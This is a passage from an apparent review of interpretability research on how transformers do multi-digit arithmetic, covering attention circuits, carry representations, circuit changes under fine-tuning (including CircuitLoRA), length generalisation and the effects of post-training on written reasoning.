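The other network was first trained on problems with the working written out before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48 + 360 and then the running sum, 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. With this method, called implicit chain of thought, the network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

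Bai and colleagues then changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on the logits for each answer digit. The middle answer digits responded to all the operand digits they should depend on in the successful network, but only to some of them in the other. A linear probe also recovered the column total, r(k) + c(k), much more accurately from the successful network.

### Storing digit pairs for later

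The successful network collects digit pairs in its first layer and retrieves them in its second. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the hundreds digit is 9. The products of digits in the hundreds column are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens column, where 3 × 5 and 1 × 1 add up to 16, carries 1, which brings the total to 19.

Long before the network writes the 9, heads in the first layer have gathered these pairs at earlier tokens:

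| Token where the pair is stored | Digits that the heads attend to | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit of 5015 | 3 and 5 | hundreds |
| Hundreds digit of 5015 | 3 and 1; 1 and 0 | hundreds |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 and 5; 1 and 1 | tens |

When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, two heads in the second layer attend to these tokens, among others. The connections for each answer digit form a separate tree, which runs from that digit to the stored pairs and from there to the operands.

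Bai and colleagues describe the stored items as partial products, but the attention heads do not multiply. A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum:

head output = α × (vector for one digit) + (1 − α) × (vector for the other)

The possible outputs form a grid of clusters within clusters, with one point for each pair of digits. For 3 × 5, the output is enough to identify the pair as 3 and 5. Something else, presumably the MLP, has to turn that pair into 15, and the analysis doesn't explain how.

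In the network's last layer, the digits form a pentagonal prism. The even digits are the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits are the corners of the other, with each digit facing the one that differs from it by 5, so 2 faces 7. This shape combines a feature of period 2 with a circle of period 5. Together with a circle of period 10 and a constant, these features explain 99 per cent of the variation in the last layer's vectors and 84 per cent in the digit embeddings. The features amount to six terms, which would explain about 56 per cent of the variation even among ten random values, so the 84 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The network that failed showed no obvious pattern.

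### Repairing ordinary training

The network trained only on answers got the units, tens and leading digits right almost at once, and then the hundreds digit. The loss on the other four digits stopped falling while still high. These digits were the only remaining source of error, so they kept producing gradients, but the network did not learn the missing links from them.

If the column totals are what is missing, training the network to represent them should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added its error to the loss:

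loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted column total − true column total)²

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy without training on written steps. It developed a similar attention tree, along with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. This is good evidence that the architecture was not the obstacle. The remedy is limited, because the trainer must already know the algorithm to supply the totals.

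Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model reached 95 per cent.

### A space before each digit

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports a simpler remedy, which is to put a space between the digits. The researchers trained a six-layer network on a million four-digit products, written with the leading digit first and no intermediate steps. Accuracy stayed at 1 per cent without the spaces, but reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent in three training runs with them.

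Without spaces, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also prepare the next. The researchers suggest that a space helps because it has no value of its own to represent. But spaces also give the network extra positions to compute at, and the researchers did not test which of the two matters. They trained only one network without spaces.

As in the other studies, the outer digits became reliable first and the two middle ones last. At the space before each digit, the carry into that column appears as an angle on a ring. To check that the network uses this angle, the researchers paired problems with the same raw total in the thousands column but different carries, 5 and 10. They copied the vector at the space from one problem to the other and let the run continue. Copying it after the third, fourth and fifth layers changed the answer digit to the one implied by the copied carry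 in 46, 67 and 84 per cent of cases respectively. Because the raw totals were equal, the vector might contain the column total rather than the carry alone.

In the ten-thousands column, the carry first appears one step earlier, at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, because the network writes that digit first and the digit depends on the carry.

Most of the remaining errors were in the middle columns and off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, but so would a small error in the angle that represents the digit.

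### From small networks to pretrained models

Both studies examined small networks trained only on four-digit products, not pretrained language models. But if two layers are enough for exact four-digit products, lack of depth is unlikely to be why a pretrained model with 32 layers fails, at least when it writes one digit per pass.

Pretrained language models probably have the same training problem. Exact long products are rare in their training data, and an answer with the right size and plausible final digits already achieves most of the reduction in loss. Ordinary text therefore provides even less pressure to learn the middle digits than a million multiplication problems do. This is an inference, because nobody has tracked a large model's predictions of those digits during pretraining.

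The remedies are less likely to transfer directly. Putting spaces between digits helped a network that had trained with spaces from the start. Llama-3.2-3B had not trained that way, and it still got only 25.0 per cent of the products right when Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits.

There is also no evidence that pretrained models build attention trees or represent carries on a ring. Llama-3-8B's losses on products in Mamidanna and colleagues' two-layer test would fit a method that gathers digit pairs in stages, but the model receives each operand in that test as a single token, so it may use a quite different method.

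Probing a pretrained model for its column totals would be a more direct test. If a probe couldn't recover the totals of the middle columns while the model wrote a four-digit product, the model would resemble the network Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone. If the probe recovered totals that were often slightly off, imprecise totals or carries would be the more likely cause of the errors.

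## What fine-tuning on arithmetic changes

Unlike the small networks that learned exact multiplication from random weights, a pretrained model already has some method of calculating before it is fine-tuned, or trained further, on arithmetic. Fine-tuning could improve that method or replace it. Results from GPT-2 XL suggest that fine-tuning builds on the existing method, because after fine-tuning on sums the model relied on periodic number features from pretraining. But a comparison of whole circuits before and after fine-tuning showed that many of their connections had changed.

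### Circuits at successive checkpoints

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose problems that their models initially did badly on. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, and trained it separately on five kinds of task:

- addition and subtraction, in five versions with numbers up to 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 (5,000 problems each);
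- multiplication and division (2,000 problems);
- continuing a sequence such as 26, 66, 106, 146 (5,000);
- finding the least common multiple of two numbers (2,500);
- evaluating a linear function such as y = 5x + 201 (5,000).

They trained on 80 per cent of the problems and used the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, they scored every connection between components with the gradient method that Kisako and colleagues later used, and kept the top 5 per cent. Faithfulness was above 80 per cent on most tasks, even before fine-tuning. The lowest figure, 77.5 per cent, was for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. At that stage the model got less than half of the problems right even with numbers up to 100, so a faithful circuit reproduces an unreliable method.

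To measure change, Wang and colleagues counted nodes (attention heads and MLPs) and the connections between them:

change rate = average over checkpoints of (number added or removed since the previous checkpoint / number in the first circuit) × 100%

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both changed less often as accuracy rose. The pattern was similar whether the researchers trained all the weights or only a few, and when they repeated the addition and subtraction experiment on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mostly by reconnecting components that the old one already used. They contrast this with earlier studies of tasks that models already did well, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing mechanism.

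### Where the changes fall

For addition and subtraction, fine-tuning added and removed connections mostly in the middle layers, and added nodes mostly in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly changed. The connections became more concentrated with larger number ranges. The circuits for the other four tasks relied more on the later layers.

Wang and colleagues found the addition and subtraction circuits by comparing prompts such as "12 + 7" and "12 − 7". A head that copies the 12 to the last token does much the same on both prompts, so its connections score close to zero. The circuits therefore show mainly how the model tells the two operations apart. In larger models, the operands reach the answer position in the middle layers. Fine-tuning might change how they get there, but this comparison would mostly miss such a change.

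For sequences, least common multiples and functions, the altered prompts changed a number instead of the operator, which makes those circuits hard to compare with the ones for addition. But the choice of prompts cannot explain the whole difference between tasks. Like the addition prompts, the multiplication and division prompts differed only in the operator, yet their circuits relied more on later layers.

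### Rewiring and size thresholds

The method of counting makes connections appear to change more than nodes. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If nine of its ten connections are replaced by nine others, 18 connections count as changed, but no node does. A small change in strength can also look like rewiring, because a connection that drops from just inside the top 5 per cent to just outside counts as removed.

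The right size for a circuit may also differ between checkpoints. Kisako and colleagues found that their fixed-size circuit for spelling out an expression could also do arithmetic reasonably well, probably because it contained more connections than it needed for spelling out. When they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, the overlap between the two tasks shrank, but the broader separation between arithmetic and language remained at every size they tried. Nobody has repeated the fine-tuning comparison with circuits sized by faithfulness.

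A circuit with too few components may matter no more than a random set of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested this on OLMo-2-1B with a multiple-choice task about colours. Removing a circuit made up of the highest-ranked 30 per cent of components reduced accuracy from at least 93 per cent to 28–30 per cent, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it to 38–63 per cent. At 10 per cent, removing random components reduced accuracy as much as removing the circuit.

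As a control, Wang and colleagues altered between 10 and 90 per cent of the prompts and extracted the circuits again. The circuits of the pretrained and fine-tuned models were more stable than those of a network with random weights, so the method detects something real in both. But they did not subtract the variation caused by the choice of prompts from the change rate. The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning substantially changes how components influence one another, but it is weaker for the claim that the model replaces its method of calculating.

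### Using the circuit to guide training

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an economical form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction from two much smaller matrices:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 32,768 values instead of about 4.2 million.

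Ordinary LoRA uses the same rank in every layer. Wang and colleagues developed CircuitLoRA, which gives a higher rank to the five layers whose connections changed most. In the table, it uses rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere, ordinary LoRA uses rank 16 throughout, and the "random layers" version gives the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models:

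| Task | Before | All weights trained | LoRA | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract, to 100 | 46.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Add/subtract, to 200 | 24.9 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Add/subtract, to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Add/subtract, to 400 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Add/subtract, to 500 | 9.9 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
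| Multiply/divide | 39.8 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Functions | 32.0 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA ranges from 0 to 8.8 percentage points, while it trains slightly fewer parameters (0.72 per cent of the model's total, compared with 0.88 per cent). Raising the rank of ordinary LoRA to 32 closes much of the gap, and all of it on sequences. CircuitLoRA also needs the circuit from a model that has already been fine-tuned, which reduces the practical saving.

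Some of the gain may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The selected layers were usually trained at a higher rate than ordinary LoRA. The comparison with random layers is fair only if those layers were trained at the same higher rate, which the paper does not specify.

The researchers also trained the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, with only the final answer as output. Accuracy rose from 0.9 per cent to 61.1 per cent with ordinary LoRA and 67.2 per cent with CircuitLoRA. It was 65.5 per cent when they chose the layers by combining the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. This suggests that the two-step calculation uses many of the same layers as its individual steps, though randomly chosen layers gave 62.3 per cent.

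The model improved without writing out steps, but the addition results don't suggest that it learned a general procedure. Every range had 4,000 training problems, so each number appeared about a fifth as often in the range up to 500 as in the range up to 100. After training all the weights, accuracy was 96.8 per cent on the smaller range and 63.6 per cent on the larger one. A model that had learned to add any two numbers should depend less on how often it had seen each of them.

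### Training only the calculation heads

Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit more directly. They trained only the 32 most important of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, most of which bring the operands and operator to the last token, and left everything else unchanged. The training data came from four collections of school word problems. They then compared this with training all the weights, and also tested both versions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and on CSQA, another question-answering test. All figures are percentages:

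| Test | Before | All weights trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub (word problems) | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| SingleEq (word problems) | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Results for the 13-billion-parameter version were similar. In the smaller model, training only eight heads gave a score of 25.4 per cent on GSM8K. Training all the MLPs as well as the 32 heads raised the GSM8K score from 27.4 to 29.2 per cent, but lowered the MMLU score from 46.4 to 43.9 per cent.

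Zhang and colleagues had found that the MLPs work out the answer, yet most of the improvement came without changing them. The model's existing mechanism for arithmetic was apparently good enough to support much better scores once it received more useful input. It is unclear whether the model also became better at plain calculation, because all four mathematical tests require it to understand a story. GSM8K's example solutions also spell out their steps, so the model could score higher there without getting better at what it computes in a single forward pass.

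Zhang and colleagues found that word problems need more than the calculation heads. Six of the ten most important heads for GSM8K were also among the top ten for plain arithmetic. The other four attended mainly to words and punctuation, and removing them lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on GSM8K but by only 2 per cent on plain arithmetic. The experiments varied the number of trained heads but did not train 32 randomly chosen heads for comparison, so they do not prove that these particular heads were the right choice.

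*RESCUE* (2026) also restricts training to selected circuits, using reinforcement learning to repair recurring errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73 per cent on GSM8K before training and between 73 and 75 per cent afterwards. Removing the same circuits also left its scores in that range. The model's GSM8K performance therefore hardly depends on those circuits, so the stable scores are weak evidence that selective training is safe.

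### Column strategies and written subtasks

People learn long multiplication by starting from the units, splitting the problem into smaller products and practising each step. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* tests versions of these strategies, and despite its title it trains small transformers from scratch. The starting point is a one-layer network that gets no five-digit by five-digit products right. The researchers then reversed the answer so that the units digit came first, added layers, or had the network write out the product for each digit of the second number. They treat extra layers as the equivalent of greater mental capacity in people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with dashes for combinations they did not test:

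| Units digit first | More layers | Written steps | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| yes | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| no | yes | no | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| no | no | yes | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 99.9 | 30.1 |
| yes | no | yes | 99.6 | – |
| no | yes | yes | 99.3 | 100 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | – |

Reversing the answer's digits hurts division because long division starts from the leading digit. For multiplication, combining reversal with more layers works as well as writing out the steps. With this combination, the network still makes one pass per answer digit and writes no intermediate products, so the improvement is in what it computes internally. This result is hard to reconcile with the failure of Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network, which also wrote the units digit first. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since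 the successful network trained on about 320,000 randomly drawn problems, roughly four times as many as Bai and colleagues used.

Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, applied a similar idea to a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They first trained it on four subtasks of long multiplication:

1. multiplying two digits;
2. adding a carry;
3. picking out a given digit of a number;
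4. attaching a digit to the left of a number.

They then trained it on 1,800 multiplications of a four- to six-digit number by a single digit, with every step written out. For 5847 × 2, the model writes that 7 × 2 is 14, puts down the 4, carries the 1, and continues until it reaches 11694. It got 42.1 per cent of new problems right, compared with 13.5 per cent for a model trained only on these worked examples.

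The improvement is entirely in written calculation. Prompting may also have contributed, because the researchers asked the model to continue, up to ten times, whenever its answer was incomplete, and they do not make clear whether the comparison model got the same help. The model was at least 99 per cent accurate on each subtask. A five-digit number needs about 20 subtask steps, and if each step were independent and 99 per cent accurate, all 20 would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining errors probably occur when the model has to choose the next step or keep track of earlier results.

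### Longer numbers

The test problems in all these experiments were no longer than the training problems. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested longer problems in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. The models they fine-tuned on addition were almost perfect up to the longest operands in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some considerably, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond it.

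They connect this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they equally fit an invented operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, otherwise 5

Scores on numbers below 57 cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, a high score within the trained range does not show that a model has learned addition. Barman and colleagues expect a model that had learned the rule to get, at most, gradually worse on longer numbers.

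A sudden collapse can have a narrower cause, though. An extra leading zero was enough to make Shintani's smallest network fail, and a fine-tuned model might similarly depend on the position of each digit. It could then be able to add a column and carry, but unable to find the right digits in a longer number. In either case, the model lacks a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

Fine-tuned models can still make many errors even on problems of a fixed length. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) trained two small models with LoRA on 12,800 examples and tested them on six-digit arithmetic. Granite 4.2 3B got 42.2 per cent right and Qwen 3.5 4B got 61.7 per cent. Sah then wrote circuits for exact arithmetic directly into the original models' weights, without any training, and accuracy reached 99.17 and 100 per cent respectively. These models' weights can therefore hold an exact procedure,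 but fine-tuning on 12,800 examples did not produce one.

### Reinforcement learning and the written carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The first version was trained on example answers. The second was also trained on preferences between better and worse answers, and the final version added reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. This training covered mathematics and reasoning in general.

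Probes could decode the carries about equally well from the first and final versions of the model, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed this information very little. Dalton could not show that either version uses it. To succeed, an intervention had to change one answer digit as if the carry had changed and leave the other digits unchanged. Distributed alignment search did this in 1 of 64 cases in the first version and 8 of 64 in the final one, while activation patching never did.

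The models' written reasoning changed more. Writing out steps significantly improved accuracy only for the final version, by 6.2 percentage points, although this gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. In a more informative experiment, Dalton had each version complete an answer using reasoning written by another version. All three did better with the final version's reasoning, and they did about equally well when given the same reasoning. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model better at writing useful steps.

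Blocking attention to the steps that applied a carry also disrupted later predictions more in the second and final versions than in the first. But the second version's reasoning did not bring the same gain in accuracy, so relying more on written carries is not enough to produce that gain. The accuracy comparisons include only finished answers, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums. They also don't show how reinforcement learning that rewarded only direct answers would affect the internal calculation.
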